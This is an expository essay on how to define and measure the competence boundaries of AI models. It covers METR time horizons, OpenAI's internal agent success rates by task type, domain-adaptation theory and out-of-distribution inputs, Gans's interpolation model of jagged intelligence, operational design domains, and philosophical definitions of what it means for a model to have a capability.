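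The 80% horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if a long task is a chain of steps and each step carries the same risk of failure, the chance of success should fall exponentially with the task's length. An exponential curve through GPT-5's 50% point would reach 80% at 44 minutes instead of 25. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks to measure one.

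Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty over part of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Outside that range, the assumption was close to correct. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% point of 25 minutes falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in skill can move the horizon a long way.

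The horizon also depends on which tasks are in the test. In early 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, removing some faulty ones, and switched to different testing software. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were wide. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation, with a smaller contribution from the software. METR's breakdown of GPT-5's results into thirds uses the older horizon, so the same tasks would be somewhat shorter relative to the new one.

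### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, it applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks in other fields, using whatever human times it could find or estimate. The models in that study are now old, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* describes the individual results as fairly noisy, but the differences between fields were large. Leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use (operating websites and desktop programs much as a person would).

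By that ratio, a model that could handle 100-minute programming tasks half the time would manage computer tasks of only one to two and a half minutes. Office workers might well describe "check these invoices" as one job whether the invoices arrive as text or sit in a web portal, but for those models the two versions could have been on opposite sides of the boundary. Bad tools may have been part of the reason. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as the others, roughly two years behind, so the size of the gap today can't be inferred from its size in 2025.

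The approach did not work in some fields. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would not fall below 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR doubts that a time horizon means much here. A question about a long film may require no more steps than one about a short clip. A person with a video player can also skip to the relevant part, so the length of a video is a poor measure even of how long a human would take. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR was surprised that the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

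METR uses the slope $\beta$ to test whether a horizon is meaningful. It leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models have a slope below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This rule seems sensible for any list of tasks, because a way of ordering or grouping tasks is useful only if success rates vary with it.

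### The newest horizons

Horizons have since become long enough to be hard to measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Its enlarged collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, the results cannot show where it would start to fail.

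METR published new measurements, with much longer tasks added, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about eleven times GPT-5's revised horizon. The 16-hour warning concerned the older tasks, so it does not by itself discredit the new figure. But according to the update's full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

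The update also included work that depends on judgement, which the models did much worse on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A manager who took "one week" as the limit for all research work would have been wrong about test design, which is part of METR researchers' own work.

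The horizon can also underestimate what an agent can do. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes AI agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler in early 2026, projects that would take people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than you would expect from a naive reading of the agents' horizons. The projects were very well specified, which may matter more than their length, since an agent with a precise specification can check its own progress.

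### OpenAI's success rates by type of research task

Success rates for separate kinds of work avoid some of these problems, because they do not assume that all tasks can be ranked on a single scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives such rates for agents working on real assignments from the company's researchers. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded without human intervention on an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its output to users. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

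Task length made less difference than the kind of task. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The comparisons by length and by kind cover different periods, and monitoring jobs may simply be shorter than coding jobs. Still, a gap of 54 percentage points between two kinds of technical work at the same company is good evidence that success varies by kind of task in ways a general average does not show.

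OpenAI's 25% success rate on complex inference coding tasks counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention. The other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so the summary in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) misreads the figure when it says that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". In its September post, OpenAI found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Some tasks may therefore be within an agent's competence boundary only if a person supervises the work.

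Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI cautions that these choices may have changed, so the rise since March does not by itself show that the models improved. If researchers notice that agents handle a certain kind of code badly and start doing the hard cases themselves, the agents' success rate will rise without any change in their ability. The rate may also fall if researchers start assigning more ambitious tasks.

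Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data and similar data from Google that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Naam estimated the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in each company's own work, then compared it with a horizon projected from the same models' benchmark scores. The projected horizon was 33 times longer than the internal estimate for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times the OpenAI estimate, which implies an OpenAI estimate of about 12 minutes.

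A gap in this direction is plausible because METR's tasks are self-contained, while ordinary work depends on context and often has no automatic test. METR (2025) had already warned that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do in the real world, since code that passes its tests can still have problems with formatting or general quality. The size of the gap is much less certain. Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, no length would reach 80% success and the 80% horizon would be zero, however skilled the agents were.

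### The problem of grain

OpenAI's figures are for labels such as "writing inference and serving code", and a label can be too broad or too narrow. For example, "summarise this contract" could mean summarising a two-page confidentiality agreement in plain English, which should be easy for a current model, or a 400-page supply agreement whose definitions refer to one another, which is harder. If the prices are in an attachment that wasn't supplied, no one could fully summarise the contract, although the user might accept a summary that points out the missing prices.

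Suppose a law office wants full summaries and a success rate of at least 95%. The rates in this example are invented:

| Type of contract | Share of requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short and complete | 60% | 99% |
| Long and complete | 30% | 90% |
| Missing an attachment | 10% | 0% |
| All contracts | 100% | 86.4% |

If the office treats "summarise this contract" as a single task, the whole task is outside the boundary, and the office can't use a model that does most of it very well. Lowering the threshold to 85% would bring the whole task inside the boundary, including contracts on which the model always fails.

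The office could use narrower labels that distinguish contracts by length, language, governing law, and whether the reader is a lawyer or a tenant. Each distinction makes the cases under a label more alike but leaves fewer of them. Ten yes-or-no distinctions produce 1,024 labels, so an office that handles 1,000 contracts a year would see fewer than one per label on average and would seldom have an earlier result to rely on. At the extreme, a label covers only one contract, for one reader, with one wording of the request, and is no help with the next contract.

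Some splits are still useful. In the example, a single question, whether all the attachments are there, separates out the 10% of requests that are impossible. The model succeeds on 96% of the remaining requests, which meets the office's threshold even though short and long contracts still share a label. A good task list would therefore add detail only where it separates success from failure.

It is hard to know which question to ask. Missing attachments are easy to think of and to check for. But in METR's thirds, tasks from similar fields and of similar length can have opposite results, and nobody has published a simple feature that tells them apart. In Tsiokos's game, the errors clustered around certain values of an intermediate total that a user would never see. If errors on contracts followed a similar pattern, the office could keep splitting its labels for years without finding the distinction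 that predicts the errors.

Using an existing list also leaves open how finely to divide tasks. Epoch AI's phase for running things covers both training runs and serving, while its phase for building things covers code. Writing serving code could reasonably go in either phase. If it went under running, that phase would include both the work at which OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time and the work at which they succeeded 25% of the time.

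Defenders of task lists can reply that users need such lists because they have to decide whether to give a model a particular job. OpenAI's researchers were already making such choices. Between January and August 2026, they gave agents much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring to do, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. Users would still have to translate any other description of competence, such as one based on the abilities a job demands, into an answer about the job. Some list of tasks is therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't mean each task on it is uniform enough for a single yes or no.

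An entry can be more useful if it includes its exceptions. The law office might write "summaries of complete contracts, with a lawyer checking anything over 100 pages". This entry is short enough to remember, and it excludes the cases most likely to go wrong. But whoever assigns the work has to check whether the contract is complete and how long it is before deciding whether the model should summarise it.

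## Boundaries drawn around inputs

The law office's two exceptions, for missing attachments and for contracts over 100 pages, describe the model's input rather than its task. A boundary could consist entirely of conditions like these. On this view, a model is competent on inputs that resemble its training data, and anyone relying on it should check how close the resemblance is.

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike those in a model's training data. "Distribution" here means the probabilities with which different inputs occur. The nearly finished boards that Bhatia's puzzle-solving network failed on are an example. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) extends the idea to today's largest models, describing them as "fundamentally bounded by their training data" despite how well they generalise.

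The view is attractive because recognizing an unusual input doesn't require knowing the right answer to it, so a check for unusual inputs could run before the model does. A theorem also supports the view.

### The adaptation bound

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) ask when a classifier trained on one body of data will work on another. One of their examples is a spam filter that is trained on existing users' email and then has to filter a new user's. They define a domain more narrowly than usual, as a distribution over inputs and a rule that gives the correct label for each input. The existing users' email is the source domain $S$, and the new user's email is the target domain $T$.

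Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that the training method can produce, and let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the two domains. Then for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ is how often the filter is wrong about the kind of email it learned from.

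The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the two bodies of email differ for filters of this type. Any two filters in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree with each other at some rate on the old email and at some rate on the new. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. Disagreement matters because if two filters agree on nearly all the old email but disagree on much of the new, we can't tell from the old email which of them is right about the new.

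The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single filter in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. If existing users want newsletters and the new user considers them spam, no filter will suit everyone, so $\lambda$ is large even if the two sets of email look identical.

Suppose a filter is wrong on 2% of the old email. The pair of filters whose rate of disagreement changes most between the old email and the new disagrees on 5% of the old and 20% of the new, so half the divergence is 15%. The best shared filter is wrong on 1% of the old email and 2% of the new, so $\lambda$ is 3%. With these invented figures, the filter's error on the new email is at most 2% + 15% + 3% = 20%, and it could easily be much lower.

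Estimating the divergence doesn't require any labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the greater the divergence. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target domain, so they assume that it is small. This is reasonable if people broadly agree about what counts as spam. But two domains can have similar inputs and still need different answers, and the divergence estimate can't detect this.

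The full theorem has one more term, because in practice one estimates the divergence from a sample. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ after adding

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. For $d = 1{,}000$, a million emails from each domain and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.68. A ceiling of more than 68% on an error rate is nearly useless, and large neural networks are far more flexible than this example. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no classification, while a language model writes text. It is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a number that a developer could publish.

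No such theorem can cover certain gaps in training. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Suppose a kind of input occurs in the target domain but never in the source. Two versions of the target problem could then agree on everything in the training data and require opposite answers on the new kind of input. A system that learns only from the source would give the same answers in both versions, so it would be wrong in at least one. Competence beyond the training data therefore always depends on an assumption that something carries over. For language, Ben-David and colleagues point to parts of speech and sentence structure, which stay largely the same from one kind of text to another.

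### What language researchers mean by "domain"

Applying the bound to text requires deciding which texts make up a domain, which turned out to be hard. For decades, the standard data for research on language software was a collection of Wall Street Journal articles. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, Plank (2016) argued that newspapers had become the standard mostly by historical accident, because their text was available, and that researchers used "domain" loosely for differences of topic, genre, style and medium.

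Plank trained software on Wall Street Journal articles to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, then tested it on other kinds of English. These are some of the results for the version that did best overall:

| Test text | Words absent from the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 20% | 97.9% |
| Emails | 29% | 92.2% |
| Twitter, one sample | 28% | 92.3% |
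| Twitter, another sample | 52% | 67.2% |
| Reviews by people over 45 | 22% | 87.7% |
| Reviews by people under 35 | 20% | 86.5% |

The two Twitter samples come from the same website, but the software handled one about as well as it handled email and mislabelled a third of the words in the other. Whether a claim of competence on "Twitter" was right would have depended on whose tweets a user had.

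The reviews are a problem for the input view. Their share of unfamiliar words was about the same as in the Wall Street Journal test, yet accuracy was 10 to 11 percentage points lower. Across all the test sets, including some in other languages, those with more unfamiliar words tended to have lower accuracy. When Plank left out the other languages and the difficult Twitter sample, the correlation was no longer significant. The six remaining test sets are too few to rule out a relationship, but the share of unfamiliar words, the obvious measure of familiarity, had mainly identified the extreme cases.

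Plank suggested thinking of every text as a point in a "variety space", whose dimensions include language, topic, genre and the author's age. A domain is then a region of this space with some typical members and no sharp edge, and a data set is a sample from it. But nobody knows all the dimensions of the space, so nobody can draw the region.

Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2016), in *Towards a continuous modeling of natural language domains*, argued against dividing language into separate domains. They found that different fields used "domain" to mean different things, such as an area with its own terminology, like a sport, or a group of related social situations, like everything people do at home. All the definitions assumed fixed categories with clear boundaries, whereas real texts overlap and language keeps changing. The web portal Yahoo, for example, once sorted websites by hand into thousands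 of categories, and many sites ended up in several. They also cited an earlier experiment on selecting training text for software that analyses sentence structure, in which automatic measures of similarity worked better than human-assigned labels. They proposed a model that would adjust gradually as language shifted with time or place, but they had not yet tested it.

*Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) recommends replacing the word "domain" with "variety". Mathematical definitions of "domain" conflict. Ramponi and Plank define a domain by its inputs alone and treat the correct labels as part of the task, while Ben-David and colleagues include the labelling rule in the domain. If two people receive the same emails but only one counts newsletters as spam, they are in different domains under Ben-David and colleagues' definition, but in the same domain with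 different tasks under Ramponi and Plank's. Ramponi and Plank thought the larger goal should be software that copes with kinds of text nobody has listed in advance.

In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary readers can recognise domains that researchers struggle to define. Twelve hired annotators labelled 9,124 sentences by genre and topic, with three people labelling each sentence. The sentences came from 11 kinds of source, including fiction, interviews and textbooks. Agreement on genre, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for five-sentence passages, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority's choice matched the real source for 68% of sentences and 81% of passages. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but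 it came from a work of fiction.

Agreement on topic was lower. With ten broad subjects from a library classification, kappa was 0.52 for both sentences and passages. With a hundred narrower subjects, it was 0.42 for sentences and 0.38 for passages. The extra context seems to have reduced agreement because annotators had often labeled single sentences "no topic", but chose among many different subjects when they had more text.

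An experiment by Barrett and colleagues shows that educated readers often disagree about which domain a short text belongs to. They conclude that people have little consensus on how to define domains, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because the annotators applied a list of labels and didn't define any. Readers would probably do better with the whole document, but many requests to a chatbot are only a sentence or two long.

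### When the training data are vast and hidden

The spam filter had a known source domain. For a general-purpose model, however, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that a single training distribution is too crude a description, because training happens in stages. A language model typically learns first from a huge body of text, then from examples of instructions and responses, and then from further data such as people's preferences between answers. A programming request in an odd format may be ordinary compared with the data from the first stage but unusual compared with the data from the second. The model may then misread the instruction and fail even though it could write the code, in which case more training on programming would be the wrong remedy.

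Wang and colleagues also point out that developers often disclose little or nothing about the data from the first stage. Without a representative sample of that data, nobody outside the company can estimate how much a new body of text differs from it.

The size of the training data is a problem even when some of the data are public. Researchers used to test image software by leaving a category of object out of the training data and then showing the system examples of it. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, rejects this method for models trained on the open web, because their categories are open-ended and nobody can verify that one is missing.

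Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a small language model on data they knew, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no spelling mistakes, so any misspelled word would be new to the model. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a combination of recurring features. When they put a typo in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%.

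This suggests defining familiarity by how a model processes an input instead of by what its training data contained. That definition would avoid the problem of secret data, but it requires access to the model's internals, which Suresh and colleagues did not have for the OpenAI models they tested.

Prompts complicate the boundary further. Zhao compares the examples in a prompt to a tiny data set from the target domain. If an office sorts complaints by codes it invented, no model will have learned them in training, but a user can paste in a few sorted complaints, and the codes are then no longer new to the model. The adaptation bound applies to one fixed classifier, but each such prompt in effect creates a different one. Examples can also do harm. If all the complaints about late deliveries in the prompt happen to come from business customers, the model may adopt the wrong rule, such as sorting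 by customer type.

Tools further extend the range of inputs a model can handle. A question about yesterday's news depends on facts that no training data could contain, yet a model with a search engine may answer it easily. Wang and colleagues note that the set of inputs a system can handle with outside resources includes all those it can handle without them, and usually more. They call this result "tautological by design". It describes what a system could do with the right sequence of searches and calculations, but a real system may choose a bad one. A model that would answer a question correctly on its own can get it wrong with a search engine if it trusts a poor website.

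### Familiar failures and unfamiliar successes

Spelling mistakes can make a model less accurate even though they are common in the web text it was trained on, which suggests that competence does not simply follow familiarity. Suresh and colleagues added typos to 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, so its error rate rose by more than half. Most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%.

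Some of these errors may come from the questions rather than the models, since one wrong letter can change a technical term and make a question ambiguous. The models are also small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be less sensitive to typos. Whether the models failed on familiar input depends on how familiarity is measured. Typos are common in web text, but they seem to have an unusual effect inside the model, since more of Llama's features became active as the typos increased. Suresh and colleagues class the typos as out-of-distribution.

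In the opposite case, GPT-6 Astra deciphered an 1809 letter in which the headquarters of Napoleon's viceroy in Italy briefed General Marmont on troop positions. Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, gave the model a blurry scan of the letter from a 1969 French army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code, two jobs that usually require different specialists, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). Nobody had published a full reading before, so the model cannot simply have memorised one. Church released the transcription, the cipher table and a program that reproduces the result. According to DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026), he says the keeper of a well-known list of unsolved ciphers checked the solution and marked the letter as solved.

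One success doesn't establish a success rate, but The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes a wider trend. Some code-breakers regret that puzzles they struggled with for years have become too easy.

A defender of the input view could reply that only the letter as a whole was new. The model had presumably learned French, methods of code-breaking and the history of the Napoleonic wars, and it compared its results with historical sources. This probably explains its success, but it makes the view much less useful for prediction, because almost any input, including the misspelled exam questions, consists of familiar parts. Unless someone specifies in advance which resemblances count, a defender can explain every success by what was familiar about the input and every failure by what was not.

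### Gans's bridge

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans specifies what resemblance means, but only for a very simple world. Every task is a point on a line, and the AI has the correct answer at scattered points. For any other task, it interpolates by drawing a straight line between the answers at the nearest known points on each side. The true answer varies randomly between those points, following Brownian motion, a standard model of random movement in which uncertainty grows steadily with distance.

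If a task $x$ lies between known points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

This is zero at each known point and largest halfway between them.

Gans pictures the line as a bridge, with known points as pylons. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span they are on is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Users similarly encounter an AI's large gaps more often than a count of the gaps would suggest, because large gaps contain more tasks.

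The error is $1 \times 1/2 = 0.5$ in the middle of a short span and $4 \times 4/8 = 2$ in the middle of a long one. The average error over a span of length $X$ is $X/6$. The walker's average error is therefore $6.8/6 \approx 1.13$, while an inspector who gave each span equal weight would report $5/6 \approx 0.83$.

Whether to use the AI depends on how much error the user can tolerate. Gans sets the benefit of using it on task $x$ at $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$, where $q$ is the error at which the user would do just as well without it. A user who cannot see where the gaps are must accept or reject the AI for all tasks together, and should accept it only if the average error is at most $q$. With $q = 1$, this user should refuse to cross the bridge, although the inspector's figure of 0.83 makes it look good enough.

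On a real bridge of this kind the spans would be irregular. If known points fall at random with an average of $\rho$ per unit of length, the average gap is $1/\rho$, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages $2/\rho$. Dividing by 6 gives an average error of $1/(3\rho)$. The rule for a user who cannot see the gaps is then to rely on the AI only if

$$q \ge \frac{1}{3\rho}$$

Doubling the density of known points halves the tolerance a user needs.

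The model also illustrates a competence boundary. If a task counts as inside when its expected error is at most 1, the region includes all of each short span but only about the first 1.17 metres from each end of a long one. The region covers about 43% of the bridge, in patches around the pylons. A user who could see these patches would benefit from the AI, even though a user who can't see them should refuse it.

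Gans argues that this unevenness persists as models improve. Twice as many pylons would give spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker would still walk 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The proportions do stay the same, but a user cares about errors that are too large to accept. On the improved bridge the greatest error is $2 \times 2/4 = 1$, so every task is now inside the boundary for a user with $q = 1$. The argument is stronger when the known points are randomly placed, because some long gaps then always remain, although they become rarer.

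### What a single line leaves out

Real requests differ in many ways at once, such as topic, length, wording and language. Gans restricts tasks to a line to get exact formulas, but notes that the inspection paradox still holds in more dimensions, since a random task is more likely to fall in a large empty area than a small one. The size of the error in more dimensions depends on further assumptions about how answers to different tasks are related.

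More dimensions also make gaps much harder to fill. If ten evenly spaced points cover a line, covering a six-dimensional space equally densely takes a million. It is also harder to tell which tasks are neighbours than it is on a line. Nobody knows the dimensions of Plank's variety space, where two contracts may be close in topic but far apart in style, and it is unclear which distance predicts errors.

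The formula for $\sigma^2$ has another limitation, which would matter even if tasks did lie on a line. Moving a task a small distance can never raise its expected squared error by more than that distance, so tasks very close to a known point always have a small expected error. Yet Gans motivates the model with small changes of wording that turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model can represent such a change only by placing the reworded task far from the original, and it provides no way to tell in advance which rewordings belong far away. It therefore explains errors on tasks midway between known points better than errors caused by a typo in a familiar exam question.

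Finally, the calculation assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. A firm whose work lay entirely on the short spans would find the AI better than the walker does. According to Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. He recommends that providers report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can weight the results by its own mix of work. This is sensible advice, but it brings back named categories, and it is difficult to choose categories within which performance is reasonably even.

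### Operating conditions for a chatbot

Some engineers prefer to write down the conditions a system is designed to operate in, as car makers do. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed using these specifications, called operational design domains (ODDs), for AI in general, including general-purpose models. Khlaaf argues that assessing such a model for every conceivable task is intractable, and compares it with aviation, where authorities certify particular designs rather than a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore recommends that developers or auditors assess the risks of each intended use separately.

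Khlaaf's outline is meant to help an assessor think of hazards before deployment. It has five main categories. The first is the application, with 17 examples such as law, finance and human health. The others are the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and computing power. A completed list would define an assigned scope, but someone would still have to measure how often the model succeeds within it.

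Khlaaf doesn't sort these conditions by whether a system could check them while running. Judging by what reaches a chatbot, they differ widely:

| Condition | Could a chatbot check it? |
|---|---|
| Language and length of the request | Yes, from the request itself |
| Interface, connected tools and attached files | Yes, if the surrounding software passes the information on |
| Application, such as law or health | Partly, from the wording |
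| The user's role and expertise | Mostly only by relying on what the user says |
| Age, disability and other protected characteristics | Rarely, and guessing them would raise privacy concerns |
| Resemblance to the training data | Not directly |

Conditions that are easy to check would make a precise boundary, but they have little to do with success. For example, "English requests of under 500 words with no attachments" covers exam questions both with and without typos. The application is a better guide to success but is harder to determine. A chatbot can probably recognise a question about drug doses as medical, and a current model may well classify short texts better than Barrett's annotators did. But it cannot determine from the question alone whether the user is a nurse about to give an injection or a novelist writing a murder, and a slightly inaccurate answer could be a failure for the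 nurse but good enough for the novelist.

The alternative is to let data determine the conditions. The method of Christensen and colleagues, which scores a new situation by its closeness to recorded ones, resembles Gans's bridge in treating known points as the centres of safe areas. Each recorded point $i$ gives the new situation $x$ a closeness score $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the scores combine as

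$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

Two recorded points with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give a total of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$, so several moderately close points can count as much as one very close point. The method also uses situations known to lie outside the ODD. If one of them scores too high, the method shrinks the safe area around the recorded point that contributes most to that score, and repeats this until all of these situations are excluded.

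Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a case from aviation, where a situation is a list of measurements such as speed and altitude. A request to a chatbot is text, which software can convert into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns so that similar texts get similar numbers. But Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their method for detecting unfamiliar situations, because a learned detector would need safety testing and an ODD of its own. An embedding network for a chatbot would need both too. It also learned from a limited body of text, so it may be least reliable on the unusual requests it is meant to help detect.

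## Boundaries drawn around capabilities

A capability is a general ability to do a kind of thing. A boundary drawn around capabilities is meant to explain why one request is harder than another, which neither a list of tasks nor a measure of familiarity does. On this view, a model succeeds at a job when it has enough of every capability the job requires.

Lifting shows the appeal of drawing boundaries around capabilities. Someone who can lift at most 40 kilograms will fail with a 60-kilogram calf and with a 60-kilogram safe, and nobody has to test them on both. If models' abilities have similar limits, a few measurements could predict success on jobs that no one has tried or named. But people already agree on what a kilogram is and what counts as lifting. For language models, they first have to settle what it means to have a capability, and then find a unit to measure it in.

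### What "can" means

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) begin with a definition they think most researchers use implicitly: a model can do X if it reliably does X in some set of conditions. They reject it because a model can be reliably right by accident. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add.

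On one definition, a model can do X if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to do X. A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X, which doesn't require a will or an intention. Evaluators can check this by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes when, and only when, the change matters to X. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should switch from 57 to 58 when 23 becomes 24, and should still give 57 when the user writes "plus" instead of the symbol. A model instructed to answer 57 fails the first check. A model that always gave a total one too low would pass both, so it would count as trying to add and failing.

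Researchers had already run such checks on BERT, an early language model. It scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but largely by following crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples written to defeat those rules.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the check has limits. In translation, any change to the input may matter, in which case the second half of the check has nothing to test. If two explanations predict the same outputs in every case, looking at outputs can't show which is right.

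Because the definition covers only attempts, evaluators exclude answers in which the model wasn't attempting the task. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 requests and succeeds at 57. It succeeds in 95% of its attempts, so it probably has the capability, but someone who needs all 100 requests fulfilled gets only 57.

Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to compare techniques. On their account, training a model on people's preferences mostly changes how often it attempts harmful requests, not how well it can carry them out. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt makes an attempt more likely, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

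If training made a model never attempt hate speech, whatever the prompt, most people would say that it had lost the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so Harding and Sharadin's account might still count it as capable. As a possible fix, they mention requiring that the model have some reasonable probability of taking an action that leads to the result.

### The model and the product

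Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difference between competence and performance with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a badly lit room. The bad light affects what he does (his performance) but not his underlying ability (his competence). A poor prompt may likewise affect a model's performance but not its competence. In these terms, a competence boundary is a boundary of performance, despite its name, because it depends on how often a system succeeds in a given set-up.

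Philosophers also distinguish general from specific ability. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) borrows the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. The player has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve there and then. Jaster's own account treats ability as success in a large enough share of possible situations, so it comes in degrees. A forecaster who is right nine times in ten is better than one who is right half the time. Whether the second forecaster "can" predict the weather depends on how much success is enough, much as a competence boundary depends on its success threshold.

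The boundary between a language model and its surroundings is a matter of choice, unlike the obvious boundary between Kevin and the room. The model's core is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with that function alone. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the prompt, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the sampling procedure that picks a token from the scores, and surrounding software such as hidden instructions, content filters and tools.

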